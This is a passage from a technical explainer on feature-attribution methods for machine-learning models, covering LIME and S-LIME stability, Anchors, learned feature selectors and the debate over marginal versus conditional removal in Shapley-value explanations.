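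Switching features on and off independently also removes this problem. When the on/off entries are uncorrelated, the amount a feature improves the fit of a weighted sum doesn't depend on which other features are in the sum, so picking the best feature at each step gives the best set of K. A feature can still be left out because the surrogate has no term for its effect.

A fraud model might compare the card's country with the delivery country, scoring an order 0.1 if they match and 0.9 if they differ, plus 0.05 if the amount is large. The order being explained has a large amount, and both countries are Brazil. Switching a feature "off" changes a country to France or the amount to small. Switching off one country creates a mismatch, but switching off both restores the match. If all on/off combinations count equally, each country gets a coefficient of exactly zero, and every procedure puts the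 amount first. Showing more features would not help, because the countries would have weights of zero. In this case the user gets a warning, because the surrogate's R² is below 0.01. Milder interactions, such as the one between "not" and "bad", are harder to spot.

### How many altered copies the choice needs

The selection also depends on which altered copies the software happens to draw. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell benign from malignant breast tumours. They ran LIME 100 times on the same case, each time drawing 1,000 altered copies and using the lasso path to select up to five features. Only three features appeared in every run.

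Feature selection can also go wrong without correlated columns. In a simpler test, the output was $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, with no noise and independent features. With 1,000 samples, about 20% of the runs picked $x_3$ before $x_2$.

S-LIME, their remedy, adds a statistical test to every step of the lasso path. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the correlations of the two leading candidates with the part of the outputs still unexplained, estimated from $n$ copies. The leading candidate enters only if

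$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2> Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\hat\sigma_1^2+\hat\sigma_2^2-2\hat\sigma_{12})}{n}}$$

where $\hat\sigma_1^2$ and $\hat\sigma_2^2$ are the estimated variances of the products that the two correlations average, $\hat\sigma_{12}$ is their covariance, and $Z_\alpha$ is the usual threshold, 1.645 for a 5% level. The factor 2 is there because the test asks whether a second, independent batch of copies would put the candidates in the same order, and both batches vary. If the gap is too small, S-LIME estimates how many copies would settle the matter, draws them and starts again. With 1,000 copies and a gap of 0.8 times the square root, for example, it would ask for $1{,}000\times(1.645/0.8)^2$, or about 4,200.

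Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of five that share four features score 0.67. They ran each method 20 times on each of 50 tumour cases and 50 intensive-care patients, then averaged the index over all pairs of runs. The intensive-care model was a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features, which are 24 hourly values for each of 25 variables.

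| Features listed | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

When LIME listed five features twice for the same sepsis patient, the two lists typically shared only about half of their features. S-LIME is clearly more stable, but the comparison favours it because LIME had 1,000 copies, while S-LIME could draw up to 10,000 for the tumours and 100,000 for sepsis. The figures therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from S-LIME's test and how much LIME could achieve with more copies.

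If two features matter equally, no number of copies can show which one to choose. S-LIME keeps drawing copies up to its limit and then completes the list without testing. Telling the reader that the two features tied would probably be more useful.

S-LIME also addresses only one kind of instability. In their survey, Knab and colleagues also use the word for changes caused by small differences in the input or the underlying model. A stable list is not necessarily a good one. In the credit example, independent switching puts savings ahead of salary no matter how many copies the software draws.

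### Enough to fix the prediction

The K largest contributions need not be enough to produce the prediction. Anchors, which LIME's inventors published in 2018, looks for a set of features that is. Its explanation is a rule $A$, such as "the message contains *free* and *prize*", that holds for the original input $x$. Two numbers describe the rule:

$$\text{precision}(A)=P\bigl(\hat y(z)=\hat y(x)\mid A\text{ holds for }z\bigr),\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=P\bigl(A\text{ holds for }z\bigr)$$

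Here $z$ is a randomly altered input and $\hat y$ is the class the model predicts. Precision is how often the prediction stays the same when the rule holds and everything else may change. Coverage is how often the rule holds. Anchors searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, often 0.95. Since it estimates precision from samples, it can establish only with high probability that a rule reaches the threshold.

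For the spam message, let the filter predict "spam" from a probability of 0.5 upwards, and let each word stay or go with equal chance:

| Words that must stay | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 1 |
| free | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| free, prize | 1 | 0.25 |
| free, prize, meeting | 1 | 0.125 |

The anchor is "free" and "prize". Requiring "meeting" too would halve the coverage and add nothing.

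These happen to be the two words with the largest LIME weights, but the two kinds of list can differ. Suppose another filter predicts spam whenever a message contains "free" or "prize". LIME would give the two words equal weights. An anchor would include only one of them, although the other is just as good a reason. Readers therefore cannot rely on a sufficient set to learn what to change, since deleting "free" from this message would leave "prize", and the filter would still predict spam.

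Lopardo and colleagues come closer to answering that question with a method called FRED. It looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the average output over the altered copies by a given share, 15% by default. In the original spam example, the average is 0.425 over all eight copies and 0.25 over the four without "free". That is a fall of 41%, so either "free" or "prize" alone would be enough. With a 50% threshold, FRED would have to list both. The length of its list therefore depends on the threshold, while the length of LIME's depends on K.

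FRED's limit of ten words also determines its sample size. If each word is missing from half of the copies, all ten words in a given set are missing from only one copy in 1,024. About 3,000 copies give a 95% chance that at least one such copy exists. The scores of large sets are probably rough, because they may be averages over as little as one copy.

### Selectors that can give away the answer

All these methods analyse each input separately, which takes many calls to the model. A learned selector, a neural network trained in advance to pick a few features of any input, needs only a single pass for each explanation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes two examples, L2X and INVASE. Each trains the selector along with a second network, the predictor, which predicts the class from the selected features alone. L2X fixes the number of features in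 advance, while INVASE penalises each one selected.

Formally, the aim is to find the smallest set of features $S$ for which

$$F(y\mid x_S)=F(y\mid x)$$

where $F$ gives the probability of each class $y$, and $x_S$ is the part of the input that the selector keeps. $F$ can describe either the data or a trained model. But because the two networks train together, they can develop a code.

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. They let L2X select a single pixel per image, and the predictor still predicted the right digit 96.0% of the time. One pixel's value is not enough to distinguish ten digits, so the selector had effectively classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in which of the 784 pixels it chose. The selected pixel would mean nothing to someone reading the explanation, despite the high accuracy.

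A selector can also leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. In patients with chest pain, a heart scan might best predict the risk of death when troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray when it is normal. If the selector picks the scan for one patient and the X-ray for another, its choice already reveals the troponin result, so it can leave troponin out.

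EVAL-X checks selections with a separate predictor trained on randomly chosen features, each kept with a probability of one half. Because the pixels are chosen at random, their positions don't encode the label, so the predictor can learn only from their values. It was right 11.4% of the time when given the single pixels L2X selected, barely better than guessing, and 50.3% of the time when given INVASE's selections. The proposed remedy, REAL-X, also trains a predictor on random selections, then uses that predictor to train the selector. REAL-X's selections scored 86.7%, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw whole images.

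REAL-X also did well on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 images by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57. On three artificial datasets, REAL-X always picked the feature that decided which others mattered, while L2X did so in 24% to 62% of cases. However, REAL-X also picked some extra irrelevant features. On one of these datasets, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

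A good EVAL-X score does not prove that an explanation shows what the model used, however. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that uses only the model's predicted label and chooses words by how strongly they are associated with it. On the Movies dataset, ten such words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, high enough that the check does not count the explanation as a code. This is not very surprising, since words typical of a label are real evidence for it. EVAL-X tests whether the chosen features predict the label, but the model may have used different ones.

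LIME and SHAP do not train a selector, so they cannot develop such a code. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that these methods can still reveal the answer, because they compute attributions for one particular class. An explanation that keeps only the features that most favour that class leaves out the evidence for the others. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital note containing the words "denies chest pain" gives a patient a 55% chance of readmission. Leaving out "denies" might raise the apparent chance to 80%.

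They also prove that if the explained class is the true label, the selected features can on average predict it better than the whole input does. If the explained class is the model's own prediction, the selected features cannot do better on average, but a particular prediction can still look more certain than it is.

How far this applies to LIME depends on the display. For text and tables, LIME's default selection ignores the sign of the contribution, so a strongly opposing word like "denies" could stay on the list. For images, the default display highlights only superpixels that favour the class. Ignoring the sign doesn't fully prevent the problem, however. In the spam example, "free" and "prize" have the largest weights whether or not the sign is counted, and the filter gives the message *free prize* a spam probability of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the full message.

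As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose favouring features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to their values for the full input. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and use it in a Shapley-based method called SHAP-KL. For the spam message, the divergence is 0.04 if "free" and "prize" stay and 0.53 for either of the other pairs. With a limit of two features, this criterion would therefore still leave out "meeting".

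## Correlated features and what it means to remove one

The spam filter can process a message with a word missing, but most models need a complete input. A credit model needs a number in every column and an image classifier needs a colour in every pixel, so a removed feature has to be replaced with something. When columns are correlated, the choice of replacement can determine which of them the explanation names as important.

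### Three removal rules

Let $S$ be the set of features that stay on, $\bar S$ the set of features that are off, and $x_S$ the explained input's values for the features in $S$. As before, $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are on. It has three common definitions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fixed reference:}\quad & v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\\
\text{marginal removal:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\\
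\text{conditional removal:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x'$ is a fixed set of replacement values, such as the column averages. $X$ is a random row of the data, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such rows.

Suppose a lender's model uses age and income, the applicant is 25, and income is removed. With a fixed reference, the explainer fills in a single number, perhaps the average income of all applicants. With marginal removal, it runs the model many times with an age of 25 and incomes from every row of the data, including 60-year-olds' incomes, and averages the outputs. With conditional removal, it does the same but uses only the incomes of 25-year-olds. If several columns are removed, marginal removal usually takes their values from the same row, so the values fit one another but may not fit the columns that are kept.

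Sarpong and Commey point out that marginal and conditional removal agree for every model only if the features are independent. For example, if income were independent of age, 25-year-olds would have the same distribution of incomes as everyone else.

The original SHAP paper defines $v(S)$ by conditional removal, but its software, KernelSHAP, assumes that the features are independent and uses marginal removal. It takes a sample of training rows, overwrites the columns in $S$ with the explained input's values, and averages the model's outputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, regard this as a poor approximation of conditional removal and offer better ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think that the paper's definition is wrong and that marginal removal is correct.

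### A column that the model ignores

The disagreement is easiest to see with a model that returns its first column, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. Both columns have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The model's output for the input (1, 1) is 1. Its average output over the distribution is 0, so the two columns' attributions sum to 1.

| Features on | $v(S)$, marginal removal | $v(S)$, conditional removal |
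|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when $x_2$ is on and $x_1$ is off. Marginal removal then averages $x_1$ over all rows, which gives 0. Conditional removal averages it only over rows where $x_2$ is 1. For two standard normal columns, this conditional average is the correlation times the known value, or 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

With two features there are only two orders in which to switch them on, so each Shapley value is the average of two differences. Marginal removal gives

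$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

and conditional removal gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.55,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.45.$$

A column that the model ignores gets nearly half the credit. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general result for a linear model $\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ with two standardised columns and correlation $\rho$:

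$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2+\frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1x_2-\beta_2x_1)$$

Marginal removal gives only the first term of each formula. The second terms can produce strange explanations. At the input (1, −1), the model that returns $x_1$ still outputs 1, but the conditional attributions are 1.45 for $x_1$ and −0.45 for $x_2$, which the model doesn't use.

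This is consistent with the Shapley rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, as Janzing and colleagues and Rozenfeld both explain, because the rule applies to $v$, not to $f$. Under conditional removal, switching on $x_2$ raises $v$ from 0 to 0.9, although changing $x_2$ never changes the model's output. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that the problem also arises in models with several outputs. The Shapley axioms require a separate attribution for each output, and conditioning on correlated columns can shift credit in each of them.

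### Rows that cannot exist

Marginal removal gives zero attribution to the column the model ignores, but it does so by running the model on unrealistic inputs. When $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ comes from a random row, $x_1$ is below −1 about 16% of the time. Among real rows with $x_2 = 1$, fewer than 1 in 100,000 have $x_1$ below −1.

Some altered rows are impossible as well as rare. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from US census data, which records marital status and relationship in separate columns. If the marital status stays at "never married" and the relationship comes from another row, the altered row may describe a "husband" who has never married. Rozenfeld's example is a child under 16 with a driver's licence.

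Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a table with two independent standard normal columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a third that is their product, $x_3=x_1x_2$. As with the debt-to-income ratio, switching off only $x_3$ almost always produces a row where $x_3 \neq x_1x_2$. A model may behave differently on unrealistic inputs than on real ones.

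Suppose one model returns the product column $x_3$ and another multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$. The two models agree on every possible row. At the input (1, 2, 2), both output 2, and each model's average output is 0.

| Model and removal rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns $x_3$, marginal | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, marginal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either model, conditional | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

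Marginal removal distinguishes the two models by their outputs on impossible rows. Conditional removal cannot distinguish them, and it gives each column some credit even when the model ignores that column. A developer who wants to know which column the code reads would prefer marginal removal, but someone who cares only about predictions for real people has no obvious reason to prefer it.

### The argument for marginal removal

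Janzing and colleagues argue from what it means for one thing to cause another. Their argument has three premises:

1. An attribution should measure the effect that a model input has on the model's output.
2. To measure an effect, one has to set the input to a value. Observing that it has this value is not enough.
3. Setting one model input leaves the others as they were.

It follows that the inputs nobody has set should keep their usual distribution, and this is marginal removal.

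The second premise is standard in causal inference. In the example, rows with a high $x_2$ tend to have a high model output, but only because they also tend to have a high $x_1$. Increasing $x_2$ alone would not change the output.

Janzing and colleagues defend the third premise by separating a person's real characteristics from the numbers that go into the model. Changing one characteristic often changes others. More education, for example, tends to raise income, but entering a different level of education in a form does not alter the income field. This distinction seems right, but it means that the attribution describes the effect of changing the form, not the effect of getting more education.

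They also tested both rules on linear models, with 1,000 runs each on artificial, normally distributed data and on smartphone sensor data. Marginal removal came closer to what they took to be the true contributions, $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the model's coefficient for column $j$. But marginal removal gives exactly this formula for any linear model, so only sampling error could have made it miss. The test shows that conditional removal gives different numbers, but it doesn't show that those numbers are wrong.

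### The argument for conditional removal

Aas and colleagues start from what a person would know if some features were hidden:

1. $v(S)$ should be the best estimate of the model's output for someone who knows only the features in $S$.
2. If features are correlated, the known ones carry information about the others.
3. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error uses this information, and it is the conditional average.

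This argument also seems valid. The two camps disagree about their first premise, whether an attribution should measure the effect of changing an input or the value of knowing it. Aas and colleagues report that their methods come closer to the "true Shapley values", but they define the true values by conditional removal, so their tests can't settle the dispute. Neither can the tests on linear models.

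Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, add the premise that an explanation should not depend on how a model behaves on inputs far from its training data. Conditional removal meets this requirement because it gives the same attributions to any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. The paper includes several experiments in support of this argument.

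The experiment on outliers is the most persuasive because the right answer does not depend on either formula. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial rows with 20 columns. In 99% of the rows, every column is a noisy reading of one hidden value, which is either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five columns are readings of the opposite value. They trained an outlier detector that classified every row correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five columns. Under marginal removal, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test at low noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional removal had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

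The marginal explanations failed because mixing rows creates new outliers. Suppose we keep columns 6 to 10 from a row whose hidden value is 1 and fill the other columns from a row whose hidden value is 0. The detector may flag this mixture as an outlier, even though none of the five abnormal columns was kept. The test puts marginal removal at a disadvantage, since outlier detectors are designed to react to unusual combinations. Marginal removal would probably cause fewer problems with a credit model.

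In another experiment, a random forest used ten yes/no columns about drug use to predict whether people had ever taken LSD, and was right 82.2% of the time. Frye and colleagues then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of columns and calculated how much accuracy each column added on average. These gains agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over many people, but not with its marginal ones. This fits a result they prove for a perfect model, whose conditional $v(S)$ is the true probability of the outcome given only the features in $S$. However, the agreement suggests that conditional attributions describe how well the columns predict the outcome, which is not quite the same as how a particular model uses them.

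Marginal and conditional removal disagree most clearly in the census experiment, where Frye and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The networks make the same prediction for 98.5% of people and are equally accurate, but the second has almost no direct dependence on sex. Averaged over the data, marginal removal gives sex a value of zero in the second network, whereas conditional removal gives similar explanations for both. Zero correctly describes the effect of the "sex" field, but it would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that the network treats men and women alike, because its predictions for real people are nearly the same as the first network's.

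A fourth experiment concerned the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail. Seven of the eight measurements were closely related weights and lengths. Frye and colleagues interpret average attributions as shares in the model's accuracy. Marginal removal gave one measurement a large negative share, while conditional removal gave every measurement a positive share.

### Objections to conditional removal

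Conditional attributions depend on which columns the explainer lists, including columns the model ignores. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a redundant column. In the example with $f=x_1$, adding an exact copy of $x_2$ to the table changes the attributions from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.40 for $x_1$ and 0.30 for each copy. The two columns the model ignores now get more credit together than the only column it uses. With nine copies of $x_2$ in the table, the share of $x_1$ would fall to 0.19. Two auditors of the same model could therefore reach different conclusions just because one lists more columns.

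Rozenfeld argues that conditional removal treats correlation as causation. If $x_1$ came first and influenced $x_2$, the only valid order would be $x_1$ and then $x_2$, and the attributions would be 1 and 0. If $x_2$ came first, they would be 0.10 and 0.90. The conditional attributions of 0.55 and 0.45 are the average of these two, as if each column caused the other. He concludes that conditional removal is "fundamentally flawed" and that the problems of marginal removal are practical.

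This objection is strong against anyone who reads the 0.45 as an effect of $x_2$. It is weaker against Aas and colleagues, because their argument is about information, and learning $x_2$ tells someone a good deal about the model's output. Rozenfeld replies that explanation is ultimately about causes, which returns to the original disagreement.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two rules depends on the application, and that neither is better in general. Rozenfeld summarises their view as using marginal removal to explain the model and conditional removal to explore relationships in the data. Their co-author Scott Lundberg also co-wrote the original SHAP paper, which used the conditional definition.

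This seems mostly right. A rejected applicant who asks which entry to change needs an attribution of zero for any column the model ignores. But a scientist looking for measurements that carry information about a disease may want to know that an ignored measurement is almost as informative as the one the model uses.

But each rule has problems even when used for the question it is meant to answer. An explanation that is true to the model may reflect how the model behaves on never-married husbands, which doesn't matter to an applicant. One that is true to the data can change when someone adds a duplicate column. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" and doubt that Shapley values suit this purpose at all.

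In practice, the choice usually depends on the software's default. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use marginal removal by default. They also offer an older method that follows the paths through the trees, but it does not reliably produce conditional attributions. In the LSD experiment, its results were closer to the marginal ones, and Kumar and colleagues note that it cannot attribute anything to a column that the trees don't contain.

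### Estimating the conditional distribution

Anyone who chooses conditional removal has to estimate how the missing features are distributed given the known ones, for every possible set of known features. With 20 columns, there are about a million such sets. If the data are roughly normal, a single formula covers them all:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}\mid x_S]=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

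Here $\mu$ contains the column averages and $\Sigma$ the variances and covariances. In the two-column example, the formula reduces to 0.9 times $x_2$. For data that are not normal, Aas and colleagues offer alternatives, including one that gives more weight to training rows whose known columns resemble those of the input being explained. This weighting works only with a few columns, because hardly any row resembles the input in 30 columns at once.

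Frye and colleagues train neural networks instead. One approach learns the distribution of the data and uses it to fill in missing features. The other skips this step and learns to predict the explained model's output directly from an incomplete input. They scored each method by the average squared difference between its estimate from the known features and the model's output on the full input:

| Data | Marginal removal | Learned distribution | Direct prediction | Best possible |
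|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The table shows how well the networks approximate the conditional average. It cannot show that conditional removal is the right rule, because the conditional average minimises this score by definition. On the drug data, where Frye and colleagues could calculate the best possible score, direct prediction closes almost the whole gap between marginal removal and the optimum, and the learned distribution about half. Direct prediction also needs roughly a tenth as many runs of the explained model, but it requires a new network for each new model, while a learned distribution can serve every model that uses the same data.

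These estimates add a second machine-learning model to the explanation, and that model has its own errors. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) objects that a network for incomplete inputs is even harder to train than the model it helps to explain. Users also cannot easily see how large the errors are. *Semiparametric Inference* reports that two current packages, shapr and xplainfi, do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for their conditional importance scores.

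Better estimates may not produce stable rankings either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends a proof about correlated columns to conditional attributions. If two columns play the same causal role and have equal effects, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. In a simulation where the effects differed by 0.10, the ranking flipped at a rate of 0.479 under marginal SHAP and 0.337 under what the paper calls interventional SHAP. These figures are weak evidence about conditional removal, because most authors use "interventional" for marginal removal and the paper describes its results as evidence about one mode of the SHAP package, not a definitive test of conditional attributions.

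### Adding causal knowledge

Frye, Rowat and Feige keep conditional removal but drop the requirement to treat all features alike. Their asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i)-v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all orders $\pi$. The weight $w(\pi)$ is zero for orders that put an effect before its cause, and all other orders get equal weight. In the example with $f=x_1$, a user who knows that $x_2$ influences $x_1$ would get 0.10 for $x_1$ and 0.90 for $x_2$.

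The user needs only a partial causal ordering, not a full causal diagram. For the census data, Frye, Rowat and Feige required only that age, sex, native country and race come before eight other columns, such as education and marital status. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3% of the model's accuracy. They attribute this to sex helping to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn predict income. Ordinary conditional values split this credit among these columns and sex, while asymmetric values assign it to sex.

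A wrong or even empty causal claim can greatly change the attributions. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) show this in *Causal Shapley Values* with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no columns is 1. When the output is 1, each column gets an attribution of 0.25. If the user declares that the first column comes before the second, the attributions become 0 and 0.50, although the columns are still independent.

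This example also limits a claim in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which uses asymmetric values to measure the importance of genes relative to features that the genes influence. According to the paper, symmetric and asymmetric values are identical under marginal removal because it treats the features as independent. This is true when the model adds up its columns, but not when the columns interact.

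Heskes and colleagues prefer to change the removal rule. Their causal Shapley values estimate what would happen to the missing features if someone actually set the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The *do* marks an intervention rather than an observation. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for entering values into the model, in which case the intervention reduces to marginal removal. Heskes and colleagues use it for interventions in the real world, where changing one feature can change others.

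They illustrate the difference with four causal stories that fit the same data. The table shows the results of their formulas for the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.9 and both columns equal to 1. The first number in each cell is for the column the model uses, and the second is for the column it ignores.

| Why the columns are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal |
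|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ignored column influences the used one | 1 / 0 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| The used column influences the ignored one | 1 / 0 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Both have a hidden common cause | 1 / 0 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 1 / 0 |
| Each influences the other | 1 / 0 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.45 |

Marginal and conditional values are the same in every row, so they cannot reflect how the columns are causally related. Causal values give credit to the column the model ignores only if changing it would change the column the model uses.

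Heskes and colleagues also explained a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explained both predictions in much the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal values also attributed part of the predictions to the season, because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Many people would probably find the causal explanation more natural, but Heskes and colleagues did not test this with users.

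Causal values require the user to supply at least a partial causal order. For columns with no order between them, the user also has to say whether they influence one another or share a hidden cause. Data alone often cannot determine this. The method also needs estimates of conditional distributions, for which the bicycle study assumed normally distributed data. It can still produce unrealistic inputs. If two columns share a hidden cause, setting one does not affect the other, so the altered rows are the same as under marginal removal.

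The causal order is certain when software computes one column from another. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear model with a root column and a second column derived from it. Once the root is on, the derived column automatically takes its correct value, so half of the derived column's marginal credit moves to the root. If the derived column's marginal attribution were 2, it would keep 1 and the root would gain 1. The user needs to know only which column is computed from the other. But when only the derived column is on, the example still draws the root at random, so some altered rows contradict the formula that links the two columns.

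### Staying close to the data

Taufiq and colleagues accept the causal argument for marginal removal but want to keep the model away from unrealistic inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, averages only over altered inputs that fall in a realistic region $\mathcal Z$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\;X\in\mathcal Z\bigr]$$

The user needs a classifier that can tell realistic inputs from unrealistic ones. The explainer draws values as in marginal removal, then discards those that the classifier rejects or gives them less weight. The model's behavior on unrealistic inputs no longer affects the explanation.

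The result depends on where the region ends. In the example with $f=x_1$, suppose that a row counts as realistic if its two columns differ by no more than 1, which is true of about 97% of real rows. With $x_2$ fixed at 1, $x_1$ must lie between 0 and 2, and its average there is 0.72 instead of 0. The attributions become 0.64 for $x_1$ and 0.36 for $x_2$. If the columns may differ by up to 2, the attributions are 0.86 and 0.14. Both limits seem defensible, and both result in a nonzero attribution for $x_2$, which the model ignores. Taufiq and colleagues report that their method is much less sensitive to the distribution of the features than conditional removal, but in this example its attributions fall between those of the two older rules, and the choice of limit determines how close they are to each.

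### Grouping correlated columns

A simpler remedy is to credit columns as a group when the data can hardly separate them. Aas and colleagues suggest this approach for dependent columns, and *groupShapley* (2021) develops Shapley values for such groups. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group, the group gets an attribution of 1 under both marginal and conditional removal.

More generally, the two rules are identical when whole groups of columns are switched on and off together and the groups are independent of one another, even if columns within a group are correlated. No altered row then combines a "never married" from one person with a "husband" from another, because both columns come from the same person. Grouping also reduces the number of sets to evaluate, to 64 for six groups.

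A group's total attribution depends on how the explainer calculates it. In the example with two copies of $x_2$, adding up their separate conditional attributions gives 0.60, and $x_1$ gets 0.40. If the copies are treated as a single feature, they get 0.45 and $x_1$ gets 0.55, as if the duplicate did not exist. Treating the group as one feature therefore solves the problem that Kumar and colleagues found with redundant columns, provided that someone has noticed the redundancy.

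However, grouping loses the detail inside each group. An applicant who learns that "income and savings" lowered the score does not know which to improve, and a broad group can hide the effect of a sensitive column, as "socioeconomic factors" hid race. Real columns also seldom fall into independent groups. In the census data, marital status and relationship belong together, but both are also related to age and sex, so any choice of groups will leave some correlation between them.

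## Tabular data: bins, categories and engineered columns

Many table columns, such as an applicant's income, are already understandable to readers, and KernelSHAP explanations use them as they are. LIME explanations use ranges by default instead, such as "income between 38,000 and 60,000".

### Why bin a readable column

Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, consider on/off features useful in a readable table when the question is how the presence or absence of a characteristic affects the prediction. An exact number makes a poor on/off feature, as the sugar example showed. It would also leave the regression almost nothing to compare, because hardly any altered row would have an income of exactly 41,000. A range avoids this problem because enough altered rows fall within it.

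Ranges also show whether a high or a low value matters, which a column's name alone does not. In Garreau and von Luxburg's example of a Boston house price, a low value for "lower status population" raised the prediction. Ranges also make each coefficient a change in the model's output, so a reader can compare a column in euros with one in years.

### From a row to on/off entries

LIME finds the three boundaries that divide each column's training values into quarters, and stores the mean and standard deviation of the values in each quarter. To create an altered row, it picks a quarter at random for each column and draws a value from a normal distribution with that quarter's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the quarter's boundaries. The column's on/off entry is 1 if the drawn value is in the same quarter as the explained row's value, and 0 if it isn't.

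Suppose the boundaries are 30, 42 and 55 for age and 25,000, 38,000 and 60,000 for income:

| Row | Age | Income | Quarters | On/off vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 34 | 41,000 | 2 and 3 | (1, 1) |
| Copy A | 41 | 39,000 | 2 and 3 | (1, 1) |
| Copy B | 29 | 41,000 | 1 and 3 | (0, 1) |
| Copy C | 71 | 59,000 | 4 and 3 | (0, 1) |

This procedure loses information twice. Binning removes the differences within a quarter, so copy A looks the same as the applicant. LIME then records only whether each value falls in the applicant's quarter, which merges the other three quarters. Copies B and C therefore look the same, although one is five years younger than the applicant and the other 37 years older. LIME measures distance between the on/off vectors, so it gives B and C the same weight, 0.72 with the default settings. With ten columns, about a million combinations of quarters are reduced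 to 1,024 vectors.

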